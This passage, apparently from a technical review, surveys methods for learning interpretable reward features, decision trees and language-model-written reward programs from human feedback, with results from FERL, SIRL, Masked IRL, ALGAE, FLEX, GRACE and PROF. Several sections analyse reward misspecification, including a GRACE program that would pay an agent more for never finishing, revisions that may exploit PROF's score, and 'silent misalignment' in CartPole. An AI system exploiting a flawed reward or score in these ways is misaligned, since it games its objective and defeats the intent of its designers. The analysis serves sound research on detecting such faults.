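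The third step needs only the order of the states, so the person doesn't have to provide any numbers. It uses the formula that Tien and colleagues fitted to preferences between movements, but compares two single states, s and s′, by their values of φ. For every pair in which s came earlier in the trace, training raises the probability that s has more of the feature than s′. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, the 2022 extension of the method, the average trace had 31 states. A trace of that length gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs, and ten give 4,650.

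Training only on the order of states within each trace could result in one trace falling from 5 to 4 and another from 2 to 1. The program also pairs the starts of different traces with each other, and the ends with each other, and trains the network to give both states in each pair the same value. Ten traces provide only 90 of these pairs, so the researchers repeated each pair five times and multiplied its influence by ten. A person who can't start a trace where the feature is strongest can give a percentage instead.

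The traces still don't determine how fast the feature falls. A feature that drops steeply near the laptop ranks the states in the same order as one that drops evenly. So at middle distances, the robot may weigh the laptop against the table differently from its teacher, even if they agree on every ranking.

The researchers first had someone who knew the method teach six features to a real robot arm. They compared the learned features with the true ones at 10,000 positions, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough for the network to learn a good approximation of the distance to the table or to the laptop. The hardest feature penalised being above either of two objects and, to a lesser extent, passing between them. The network learned the general shape of this feature, but learned the detail only when the researchers reduced its inputs from 27 numbers to the nine that mattered.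 The designer therefore no longer writes the feature's formula but still has to choose its inputs carefully.

In one of the six tests, the teacher gave traces with the laptop in various places, and the researchers then put it somewhere new. The learned feature still closely resembled the true one, though the teacher recorded 40 traces for this test instead of the usual 20.

Bobu and colleagues then tested whether such features lead to better rewards. They gave the robot two known features and left a third for it to learn. They compared FERL with a deep version of maximum entropy IRL, which received the known features, the raw state and up to ten full demonstrations. The demonstrations contained more states than the traces, but FERL's reward was still closer to the true one at every amount of data. The deep IRL reward did not steadily improve as demonstrations were added.

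The 2022 extension also let the teacher start with no features. When the true reward depended only on the distance to the table, ten demonstrations were enough for the deep network to perform as well as FERL. When it depended on three features, FERL did better with 30 traces and three demonstrations than the deep network did with 30 demonstrations.

These teachers were experts. In the user study, 12 novices taught three features with ten traces each. Because of the pandemic, they had to drag a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to an untrained network's. The remaining gap between novices and experts was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), but a study of 12 people can easily miss a real difference.

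When the robot lacked only one feature, combining the novices' version of it with an expert's corrections gave better rewards than the deep network learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. But when novices taught every feature, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* found no significant advantage over the deep network. The researchers attribute this to the mouse and flat screen, which made distances hard to judge, and note that the deep network had better data. The result still suggests that errors in several taught features can cancel the benefit of teaching them.

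The participants also had an easier task than most robot owners would. All had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach. Someone who wants the robot to move "comfortably" might not know where to begin a trace.

A taught feature has a name that people recognise, because it describes what the teacher had in mind while moving the robot's arm. The network, which has about 6,000 parameters, may have learned something else. But it outputs a single number for each state, so a program can colour a map of positions by that number. The teacher can then see whether the map fits the name. Participants saw such maps after teaching, and most concluded that the robot had learned the right feature.

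### Adding one learned feature to a hand-made list

FERL requires the teacher to know what is missing. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, asked only which of two movements a person preferred. Their reward for a simulated car is

r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄ + w₅φ₅,

where the first four features are hand-made (keeping to a lane, keeping up speed, pointing along the road and avoiding the other car) and φ₅ is a small neural network. The network receives the car's sideways position, heading and speed, and its distance from the other car.

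Fifteen licensed drivers each compared 100 pairs of trajectories. The program chose the pairs as it went along. It kept a probability distribution over the four hand-made weights, looked for two plausible sets of weights that were far apart, and showed the driver the best trajectory under each. An earlier method had produced pairs such as one car that kept crashing and another that left the road and reversed, which reveal little about how someone likes to drive. After the comparisons, the program trained the network and adjusted all five weights together.

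On 75 further comparisons, adding the learned feature improved prediction accuracy by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers. The exception was the driver whose choices the hand-made features already predicted best. With hand-made features alone, nearly every driver's reward led to almost the same trajectory. Adding the learned feature made the trajectories visibly different from driver to driver.

The drawback was that φ₅ had no clear name. For one driver, it was high when the car pointed straight ahead, low near the other car and outside the road, and highest just to the left of the other car. This overlaps with what the hand-made features measure, so the weights on those features lose some of their meaning. For some drivers, φ₅ even favoured turning right, and a large weight on the hand-made heading feature cancelled the effect. Someone who read only that weight would conclude that these drivers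 cared unusually strongly about driving straight.

Plots of φ₅ helped the researchers notice that the feature had the same value in front of the other car as behind it. The network's inputs included the distance between the cars but not which was ahead. When the researchers added an input that showed whether the gap was growing, the feature for this driver favoured being in front. Hand-made features can contain mistakes too. The researchers designed them so that higher values are better, but the printed formula for lane keeping increases as the car leaves the centre of its lane. The formula probably lacks a minus sign, and a reader can notice this without a plot.

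The study can't show whether the learned feature transfers, because the other car followed the same path in every training and test comparison. A preference for being to its left might reflect a preference for overtaking or a reaction to this particular car, which always moved from the right lane to the middle one. Each driver also had to answer 100 questions to get a feature that applied only to them.

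### Judging which movements are alike

People can share the work of teaching if the system learns features that are useful to many of them. A person who wants a mug kept near a laptop and a person who wants it kept away have opposite preferences, but both rewards depend on the mug's distance from the laptop. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore ask people about similarity instead of preference. A person watches three movements and picks the two that are most alike. This assumes that two movements seem alike when they agree on everything that matters, even if their paths look different.

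A network turns each movement into a short list of numbers. Let d be the squared distance between two such lists. If the person picks movements a and b and leaves out c, the loss is

max(0, d(a, b) − d(a, c) + α) + max(0, d(a, b) − d(b, c) + α).

The training loss is zero once a and b are closer to each other than either is to c by a margin of at least α. After training, the program learns each person's reward from comparisons, using the learned features instead of the raw movements.

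In simulation, 2,037 numbers described each movement of a robot arm, and the simulated person cared about four features. With 1,000 similarity answers, SIRL's lists predicted the true features better than those of any other method in the test. They also led to more accurate rewards for 20 new preferences. With only 100 answers, the rewards were no better than chance. Networks first trained on other people's preferences often did worse than a network with random parameters, probably because they had learned features that only happened to accompany the preferred movements.

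The user study used only two features, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. Ten people gave 100 similarity answers each, and the researchers trained one shared network on all of them. Its lists were about twice as good at predicting the true features as those of a random network. The rewards were also more accurate, but by much less than in simulation. Most encouragingly, the network still helped to learn a person's reward when it was trained only on the other nine people's similarity answers, apparently by as much as when that person's answers were included. A new user may therefore be able to skip the similarity questions and answer only enough comparisons to set their own preferences (70 in this study).

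Some participants found the questions hard when the features conflicted. If one movement matches a second in distance from the table and a third in distance from the laptop, a person has to decide which match matters more, and their preferences may again influence the answer. Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that they had almost "engineered" the participants' ideas of what mattered by explaining the two features in advance.

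The numbers in SIRL's lists are unlabeled, and nothing in the training makes each one match a feature a person could name. The loss depends only on the distances between lists, and rotating all the lists together leaves them unchanged. If one number measured closeness to the table and another closeness to the laptop, a network that instead stored their scaled sum and difference would fit the answers equally well. The researchers could test for the distance to the laptop because they already knew to look for it, but an engineer with an unfamiliar list of numbers would not know what to test for.

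SIRL's main tests varied the people and the movements but not the layout. SIRL also used a small grid, where the network received the robot's path but not the positions of the objects, so it could not respond if someone moved the laptop.

### Instructions that mark what matters

People can often explain why they prefer one movement to another, which their choice alone doesn't reveal. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds reasons to preferences, and other projects combine language with demonstrations. An early version of this idea, *language-guided state abstraction*, uses a language model to select which parts of the scene the robot's state should include, based on an instruction. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* that the first systems of this kind used the smaller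 state for imitation, so they never inferred an objective that explained the demonstrations.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to rewards. A robot arm hands over a mug of coffee near a table, a laptop and a person. The state consists of 19 numbers: three for the gripper's position, nine for its orientation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the table's height. Each demonstration comes with an instruction, which a language model uses to mark every number as relevant or irrelevant. A single reward network takes both the state and the instruction as input, so it can represent many preferences.

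The marks enter through an extra term in the loss. For each number j that the language model has marked irrelevant, the program adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to that number and measures how much the reward changes:

loss = maximum entropy IRL loss + λ Σ |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|.

The sum covers the states in the demonstrations and all their irrelevant numbers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the instruction is "Stay close to the table" and the reward changes by 0.3 when the program changes the laptop's position. That adds 0.3λ to the loss, so training will tend to remove the reward's dependence on the laptop's position unless that dependence improves the fit to the demonstrations by more than 0.3λ.

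Hard masking, the simpler alternative, sets every irrelevant number to zero before it reaches the network. If the language model wrongly marks the laptop as irrelevant, hard masking removes all information about where the laptop is. With the penalty, strong evidence in the demonstrations can still override the mistake.

Hwang and colleagues tested both versions on simulated people who wanted, disliked or ignored each of five features, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences. They trained the network on 40 preferences, adapted it to 30 others, and evaluated it on new movements with the objects in new positions. The score was the share of movement pairs in which the learned reward was higher for the better movement.

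Masked IRL did well with as few as five demonstrations per preference. A network that received the instruction but no marks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to reach a comparable score, though the paper's abstract gives 4.7 as a maximum and also reports a performance gain of up to 15%. Hard masking needed up to 33% more demonstrations than Masked IRL. With perfect marks, both hard masking and Masked IRL beat the network without marks. With the language model's marks, Masked IRL still beat that network, but hard masking did poorly, especially with many demonstrations.

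Real instructions may be too vague to produce reliable marks. If a person says only "Stay away", a second language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and suggests what the person wanted the robot to avoid. In tests with one preference at a time, its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. The table shows how this affected the marks.

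| Instruction | Share of marked numbers that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that were marked |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then clarified by the language model | 71% | 88% |
| Clear | 79% | 100% |

Clarifying the instructions made the language model more selective in marking numbers as relevant, but it also missed slightly more of the relevant ones. Even with clear instructions, about a fifth of the numbers it marked as relevant were not.

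In the real-robot test, two experts guided an arm through 1,200 demonstrations, covering 50 preferences and 12 arrangements of objects. Hwang and colleagues used each learned reward to pick the best of a set of recorded movements and measured how much true reward that choice lost. On preferences outside the training set, the loss was 44.8% lower with the language model's marks than without marks, and 59.4% lower with perfect marks.

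These are good results for new layouts, but the tests were less demanding than full planning. The robot could choose only among recorded movements, so it could not discover a behavior like the spinning arm in Tien and colleagues' experiments.

The marks also don't constrain how the network uses the relevant numbers. For "Stay away from the laptop", both the gripper's position and the laptop's position are relevant. A reward based on the laptop's usual location would depend only on the gripper's position, so it would incur no penalty. Only demonstrations with the laptop in different places can rule out such a reward.

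All 19 numbers have names, so a person can read the marks and object if the laptop's position is missing. The features that the network computes from those numbers remain unnamed.

### Features that a language model writes

Language models can also write the missing feature as a short piece of code. In ALGAE, a method by Peng and colleagues, the robot uses maximum entropy IRL to learn weights for its current features, then plans the best movement under those weights. A language model receives this movement, the person's demonstration and a description of the scene, and names one feature that could explain the difference. It then writes code to compute that feature, the robot learns the weights again, and the cycle repeats until the robot's movement is close enough to the demonstration.

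The code resembles a hand-made feature because it has a name, such as "distance to laptop", and the program can compute it wherever the laptop is. Peng and colleagues tested this by moving the relevant object after training. The table shows the results for a simulated arm in four tasks, each depending on a different missing feature. Scores range from 0 for the worst possible movement to 1 for the best.

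| Method | Distance to laptop | Distance to table | Cup upright | Distance to person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Reward learned from the raw state | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Language model lists all features at once | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Language model chooses features and weights | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| ALGAE | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

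The reward learned from the raw state was hardly better than moving at random. ALGAE did much better than the other methods on the laptop feature but only slightly better, or no better, on the other features. When the language model had no demonstration to explain, it tended to propose many irrelevant features. Teaching took little effort, with three demonstrations per task in a further test on a real robot. However, the simulated experiments used the true features to decide when the robot's movement was close enough. Outside a simulation, a person would have to judge this.

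ALGAE can only add features, but FLEX, the method presented in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (October 2026), can also remove and broaden them. Suppose a robot carries coffee over a laptop and the person types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX uses a language model to check whether the current features cover the complaint and, if not, adds the distance to the laptop. It then uses the model to infer what the person's broader aim might be and replaces the feature with the distance to any electronic device, a step that *GIFT* had proposed on its own. Finally, it removes features that seem irrelevant, such as the distance to a wooden bowl. It learns the weights of the remaining features from demonstrations.

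The researchers built seven small grid tasks that needed different combinations of these edits. In the task that needed all three, FLEX scored 0.99 on a similar scale, compared with 0.69 for ALGAE and 0.83 for a method that starts from a long list and only removes features. A language model that rewrote the whole list in one step scored 0.78 on that task and between 0.64 and 0.99 on the others.

In a simulated arm task, the researchers changed the objects between five successive corrections. FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well as the objects changed. The other methods got worse as corrections accumulated. In a separate study, 12 people watched simulated movements and typed their own corrections to teach a preference the researchers had given them. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for performance, for understanding their intentions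 and for avoiding unintended effects.

Broadening a feature can also supply a weight for an object that never appeared in training, such as a phone. Once the phone and the laptop share the feature "distance to electronic devices", the weight learned from the laptop demonstrations applies to both. This works only if the person minds coffee on a phone about as much as coffee on a laptop, and the program has no evidence that they do. According to the paper, a language model's common sense works for widely held preferences but fails for personal or surprising ones.

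FLEX would help less with wet floors, which never appeared in the dry corridor. It uses corrections only to choose features, so even "Stay *even further* away from the laptop" does not directly change a weight. The correction "Avoid wet floors" would also leave the weight on wet floors as uncertain as before.

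## Can a reward be learned as a tree or program that people can read?

A reward built from readable features can still be hard to read if it combines them in complicated ways, so some researchers restrict the whole function to a small tree of yes-or-no tests or a computer program. FIRL's rewards already amounted to trees with one score per leaf. Later researchers learned trees from people's preferences, and language models now write reward programs from demonstrations.

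### Growing a tree from preferences

Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, fitted trees to choices between pairs of recorded movements. Each branch compares one variable with a threshold, such as whether the distance to the goal is below 1.16. Each leaf holds a single number, which is the reward for every state and action that reaches it. The algorithm has four steps:

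1. It gives each movement a total score, choosing the scores that best explain the preferences.
2. It sets the reward of each leaf to the average score per time step of the movements that pass through it. A movement counts for more if it spends more steps there.
3. It splits a leaf in two, choosing the leaf, variable and threshold that bring the leaf rewards closest to the movements' scores. It repeats this until the tree reaches a maximum size.
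4. It undoes the splits one by one and keeps the tree with the lowest sum of prediction error and a fixed penalty per leaf.

The second step spreads each movement's score evenly over its steps, because a preference doesn't show which part of the movement the person liked. Suppose two movements in the corridor last ten steps each. The better one scores 10 and spends eight steps at the charger, while the other scores 0 and spends one step there. The leaf for the charger then gets a reward of 8/9, or 0.89, and the leaf for the rest of the corridor gets 2/11, or 0.18, although nothing there deserves a reward. An irrelevant place can get a high reward in the same way if nearly every good movement passes through it.

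Bewley and Lecue learned reward trees from the preferences of 62 people on four simulated tasks, with about 600 answers per task. On two tasks, balancing a pendulum and landing a spacecraft, policies trained on these trees did almost as well as policies trained on trees learned from error-free simulated preferences. On the other two, a maze and a car that had to drive to a goal, the trees led to bad behaviour.

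The car's tree shows what went wrong. It gives the highest reward within 1.16 of the goal and a smaller one within 5.84, as it should. Farther away, it penalises leaving a narrow corridor around the car's starting line and rewards facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, so it reached goals on the right more easily, and most successful drives in the data went straight ahead along that corridor. After training on this reward, the car sometimes drove to the goal and sometimes stayed in the corridor. Bewley and Lecue conclude that the corridor rule would not have appeared with other starting positions or more balanced data.

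None of the trees the researchers learned from people's preferences tested an action, so these rewards depended only on the state, which is the form AIRL needs for its transfer guarantee. The researchers are wary of generalising from so few tasks.

### Trees compared with networks

In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) compared trees with neural networks on three simulated flying tasks. An aircraft had to join another in formation, chase it as it turned at random, or land. The researchers also changed the tree algorithm to choose the leaf split that corrects the most wrongly predicted preferences. Each model learned from 1,000 preferences that a program generated from a known reward. The table shows the median loss in performance, as a share of the gap between planning with the true reward and acting at random.

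| Reward model | Formation | Chase | Landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.0% | −3.0% | 1.4% |
| Tree, new splitting rule | 12.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Tree, old splitting rule | 28.4% | 12.6% | 6.2% |

A negative loss means the learned reward led to better flying than the true one, possibly because it gave the planner more guidance along the way. The new rule beat the old one on every task, but the network did better than both. The trees had about 20 leaves.

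The trees did worst on formation flying, although its true reward is the simplest of the three, a weighted sum. This is probably because a tree can represent a steady slope only as a series of steps, and an aircraft earns no extra reward for improving its position within a step. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap between trees and networks narrows as the true reward becomes more complicated, but say this needs more experiments.

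Their best tree for the chase has 17 leaves. It correctly gives a low reward below an altitude of 50, and the aircraft broke that limit in only 8 of 500 flights. But the true reward favours a distance of 20 from the other aircraft, and the smallest distance the tree tests for is 43.3. The tree also tests variables that the true reward doesn't use, and one leaf takes its value from a single recorded moment. Bewley and colleagues found these faults by reading the tree. Yet planning with this tree worked slightly better than planning with the true reward, so the faults did no measurable harm in that environment.

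### Trees with soft branches

Testing one variable at a time doesn't work for images, because no single pixel means much. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, used trees in which each branch weighs all the inputs together. At each branch, the probability of going left is

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b))),

where x is the list of inputs, and w and b are learned. To compute the reward, the program multiplies each leaf's value by the probability of reaching that leaf, then adds up the results. Every part of this formula changes smoothly, so gradient descent can fit the branches and leaves together, using the same preference formula as Tien and colleagues.

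After training, a user can keep this average over all the leaves or use only the value of the most probable leaf. With a single leaf, a reader can trace each reward to a few decisions, but the reward changes in jumps, which can make it harder to train a policy.

Kalra and Brown first tested the method on CartPole, a simulation of a cart balancing a pole. The true reward is 1 for each step that the pole is within 12 degrees of upright and the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre of its track. The training data came from random actions, and the pole usually fell long before the cart reached either limit. The learned tree had three branches. In plots of these branches, the reward depends mostly on the pole's angle, and no branch clearly marks the limits of the track.

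The researchers then optimised each reward from the usual starting position and from the edge of the track. The table gives the average true reward, out of 200.

| Reward used in training | Usual start | Start at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, average over leaves | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Tree, most probable leaf | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |

Kalra and Brown call this "silent misalignment" because nothing looks wrong until the starting position changes. The network had the same fault, but they found it only by training a policy.

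Kalra and Brown also tested the trees on grids where each cell contains a picture of a handwritten digit that determines the reward. With the digits 0 to 3, a tree with four leaves reached 95.3% of the best possible return when it used only the most probable leaf, compared with 99.5% for a network. With all ten digits, a tree with 16 leaves reached 92.9% and a network 97.7%. They could explain the small tree, in which one branch separates 1s from 2s and another separates 0s from 3s, but they found the larger one hard to interpret. Even a single branch has a weight for each of the picture's 784 pixels, so a person has to interpret an image of the weights instead of reading a rule.

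On two Atari games, the trees scored well below the networks. Averaged over the middle half of the runs, the best tree scored 29.3 on Breakout and a network scored 48.9. On Beam Rider, the scores were 94.9 and 254.9. To examine a branch, the researchers compared the screens it was most and least likely to send left. They found that the Breakout tree rewards screens with missing bricks instead of the moment when the ball hits a brick. The Beam Rider tree gives no reward for destroying an enemy ship, apparently because the yellow flash of the explosion resembles the flash when the player loses a life. Policies trained on either this reward or the network's moved to one side of the screen and never fired.

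### Programs that a language model writes

A program can do things that a tree of thresholds can't, such as finding the nearest red ball on a grid. In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (Zhou and Li, 2021), an engineer writes the structure of the program, and an algorithm uses demonstrations to infer details such as the reward for each sub-task.

GRACE, the method of Sapora and colleagues, leaves the structure to a language model as well:

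1. The model reads some expert demonstrations and writes several Python functions, each of which takes a state and returns a reward.
2. A search program scores each function by how well it separates expert states from other states. It picks functions with high scores and gives the model their code, along with examples of states that they scored wrongly. The model writes revised versions, and the search program keeps the best ones. It repeats this for up to 100 generations.
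3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the best function for a limited time. The states that this policy visits join the negative examples, and the search continues.

The third step helps because a policy may find ways to earn reward that never occurred in the original data. Sapora and colleagues needed it only for their simulated robots.

The score of a function r is

average of log D over expert states + average of log(1 − D) over other states,

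where D is the output of AIRL's discriminator with r in place of f. Sapora and colleagues chose this score so that the rewards would transfer, but GRACE has no counterpart to AIRL's second network, h, on which the transfer guarantee depends. When a policy fails to learn from a reward, the researchers even ask the model to add bonuses that grow along the expert's path. Nothing ensures that these bonuses leave the best behaviour unchanged.

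### How well the programs work

BabyAI is a simulated grid world with rooms, doors and coloured objects, where an agent follows written instructions. Sapora and colleagues compared GRACE with GAIL, an adversarial method that preceded AIRL. GRACE received eight demonstrations per level and GAIL received 2,000. The table gives success rates on some of the 20 levels and for a single reward that covers many levels.

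| Level | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open a door at a given location | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Pick up an object | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Sort objects by colour (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
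| One reward for many levels | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

Agents trained with GRACE's rewards sometimes did better than agents trained with the true reward, which is given only for finishing the task, because GRACE's programs also reward progress. The comparison with GAIL is uneven because GAIL's reward network worked from pictures, while GRACE's programs received a table listing the type and colour of the object in every cell.

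Sapora and colleagues designed the three new levels so that the language model could not have seen their code in training. On two of these levels, policies rarely or never succeeded even with the true reward, so those levels are poor tests of a learned reward. On the third, policies succeeded less than half as often with GRACE's reward as with the true reward. Some of GRACE's success on the older levels may therefore come from the language model's familiarity with BabyAI, though a single level is weak evidence.

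GRACE also sometimes inferred the wrong reward from the demonstrations. For the level with two doors, it often produced a reward that did not depend on the order in which the agent opened them. For the sorting level, it sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both objects, wherever they ended up. Sapora and colleagues say a suitable counterexample easily fixes such errors.

For simulated robots, they compared two language models, GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B. GAIL and AIRL each received 200 demonstrations.

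| Robot | True reward | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3-Coder | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE clearly beat AIRL on the ant but lost to it by a clear margin on the humanoid. The researchers suspect that the language models struggle to reason about the long lists of numbers describing the humanoid's state. On the walker, GRACE's results varied so much between runs that the differences mean little. Each task took about 2,000 calls to the language model, consistent with 20 revisions in each of 100 generations.

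The third test used the clock app on Android phones. GRACE learned from 12 recordings of people setting a timer and eight each of people starting and pausing a stopwatch. On recordings it had not seen, it perfectly separated the expert's states from those in the negative recordings. But the negative recordings came from other apps, such as the calculator and the calendar, which are easy to tell apart from a timer. Sapora and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they trained policies on the rewards in AndroidWorld, a phone simulator. They conclude that the rewards are useful for real tasks, but they report success only as an average over the three tasks.

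### Later reward programs

Most other methods for writing reward code start from a description of the task. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions a few exceptions, including a 2024 method that generates rewards from videos of demonstrations.

*PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) combines a description with a single expert movement. A good reward should give the expert's movement a higher total than most other recorded movements, and a higher total than copies of it with random noise added. PROF scores a program by averaging how often these two conditions hold, with a small tolerance. A language model then compares the best program with the worst and revises the best. Scoring a program doesn't require training a policy, so PROF can work entirely from recorded data.

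On nine sets of recordings from simulated robots, policies trained with PROF's rewards scored 724.8 in total, compared with 692.4 for the true reward and 713.3 for the best earlier method. Performance peaked after one round of revision for the robots and two for mazes, then fell. Sun and colleagues suspect that further revisions begin to exploit the score. Their results don't show how much PROF inferred from the demonstration, because the language model was also given the task's objective and a definition of every observation and action. GRACE received no such description in its experiments.

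*WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) uses neither demonstrations nor a task description. A model that can interpret images compares the behaviour of policies trained on different reward programs and judges which is better. This removes the need to collect demonstrations, but the model has to infer what the agent should be doing, and the researchers acknowledge that the same behaviour can fit several objectives.

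The choice of language model has made little difference so far. In GRACE, the two models produced similar results on every robot. With PROF, total scores on the half-cheetah were 179.6 for GPT-4o, 180.7 for DeepSeek V3 and 177.8 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, so the comparisons are weak evidence of what current models could do.

### What the program can read

With GRACE, designers don't have to write features, but they still have to choose which measurements the environment gives to the code. A BabyAI program can calculate the distance to the nearest red ball because a designer chose to include the type and colour of every object in the table.

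*InterEvolve* (2026), which writes reward programs for humanoid robots, uses a validator to discard any program that tries to read a feature the designer has not declared. Even WATERFALL, which withholds as much information as possible from the language model, gives it a description of the observations and actions its code can use. Triantafyllidis and colleagues say that no method can generate executable rewards without such an interface.

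*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to search for the reward and the observations together, starting from the raw state of a simulator. This leaves fewer choices to the designer, but somebody still has to build the simulator. In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, Memery and Subr (2026) used a language model to write small programs that detect events such as a ball rolling over an obstacle. Other programs can then build a reward from these named events. The detectors work across many scenes of one physics simulation, but each new simulation needs its own set.

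Reward programs are harder to write for raw images because, as Sapora and colleagues point out, nobody can easily write code that recognises a cat. They suggest letting the program call a trained object detector. The program would stay readable, but the meaning of "cat" would again depend on a neural network.

### New levels and changed environments

BabyAI creates a new arrangement of objects for each episode, so GRACE's rewards had to work across different layouts within a level. GRACE received eight demonstrations of each of the three new levels and learned a new reward, so these levels did not test transfer. The phone experiment comes closer to testing it, because the demonstrations came from a separate dataset and the policies trained in a simulator, but both used the same app.

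Fu and colleagues changed the dynamics to test AIRL, but none of these tests of trees and programs did. The clearest change in these tests was in CartPole, where only the starting position differed, and the learned rewards failed.

With longer episodes, one of GRACE's BabyAI programs could reward an agent more for never finishing the task than for finishing it, even if the grid, the objects and the effects of actions stayed the same. The program gives a reward of 100 when the agent faces the target object, which ends the episode. Otherwise it gives 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance to the object in cells. An agent that stands next to the object but faces away from it therefore earns 0.5 per step. Episodes lasted at most 100 steps and the discount factor was 0.999, so standing there for a whole episode is worth about 48, less than the 100 for turning to face the object at once. If episodes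 lasted 1,000 steps, standing there would be worth about 316.

### How much can a person read?

This calculation is possible because the program is short and its parts have clear names. GRACE's reward for setting a timer is much longer, at 220 lines. It gives 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 for typing the right digits in order, and 100 when the time is correct, even if the timer has not started. Most of the code handles the different ways the screen can display a time. Three of its functions have no effect on the reward, but a reader has to trace the whole program to find this out. The program looks for the English word "Timer", so it would not recognise the tab on a phone set to French.

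Bewley and Lecue limit the length of a reward with a fixed penalty for each leaf, and Memery and Subr penalise long event detectors. GRACE's score has no such penalty, so a revision that adds 50 lines to correct one more example scores higher than the shorter original. However, in the experiments with many BabyAI levels, the language model began to reuse functions it had already written, which makes a long program easier to follow.

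A short program can also be hard to read. GRACE's printed reward for the hopper has only 36 lines, but it refers to measurements by number, such as `state[5]`. A reader must check the simulator's documentation to learn that this is normally the forward speed.

The comments in the program are also misleading. One line adds twice the smaller of 0 and `state[0]`, which its comment calls a bonus for negative values. But if `state[0]` is −1, the line adds −2, and a later line subtracts another 0.5. A value of +1 also lowers the reward by 2. The program therefore penalises any departure from zero. Policies trained on GRACE's hopper rewards still achieved 97% of the score of policies trained on the true reward, so their performance gave no reason to check the comments.

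## Do readable rewards help people find mistakes?

To find a fault like the one in the hopper program, a person has to understand the parts of the formula and work out what behaviour it produces. User studies suggest that people can do this for very small tasks, but even specialists often fail when the task gets slightly harder. The weights can also mislead a careful reader, because many sets of weights may fit the same demonstrations.

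### Knowing the weights and predicting the behaviour

Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah of MIT reasoned in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) that people can teach a robot more efficiently if they can see what it has misunderstood. In *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), Sanneman tested four measures of how closely a person's idea of a reward matches the robot's. A statistical analysis found two separate components, which were knowing the features and weights and knowing the behaviour they produce.

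A *feature ranking* test measures knowledge of the weights. Participants rank the features by importance, and the researchers break both this ranking and the true one into pairs:

score = pairs in both rankings / pairs in either ranking.

Suppose the true order is laptop, steps, window, and a person answers laptop, window, steps. The two rankings agree on two ordered pairs and contain four different ones in total, so the score is 0.5.

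A *best demonstration* test measures knowledge of the behaviour. Participants show the route they think the reward favours, and the score is

1 − (R(best) − R(person's)) / (R(best) − R(worst)),

where R is the total reward of a route. If the best route scores −14, the worst −24 and the person's −16, the result is 0.8. This is the expected value difference on a scale from 0 to 1, with the person in place of the learned policy.

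*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared many ways of explaining rewards with different numbers of features. With more features, participants reported a higher workload and understood the reward less well. Telling them about the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity, but giving them full or nearly full information increased their workload. Grouping related features was the next best approach, and it reduced the workload when the reward was complex.

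However, grouping could make a fault harder to find. If four kinds of turn have a weight of −1 and a fifth has a mistaken weight of +3, the average weight for "turns" is −0.2, which looks harmless.

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, measured how much detail people need. They used a 5 by 5 grid with a reward between −1 and 1 in each square, and a program that sorts the squares into groups. If X is the square, Y its reward and Z its group, the program maximises

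I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z),

where I is the amount of information, in bits, that one quantity gives about another. The first term favours groups that predict the reward. The second penalises detail, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Participants saw between one and eight groups on a coloured map, so the *complexity*, I(X; Z), was at most 3 bits. The *distortion* of a map is the mean squared error in predicting a square's reward from its group.

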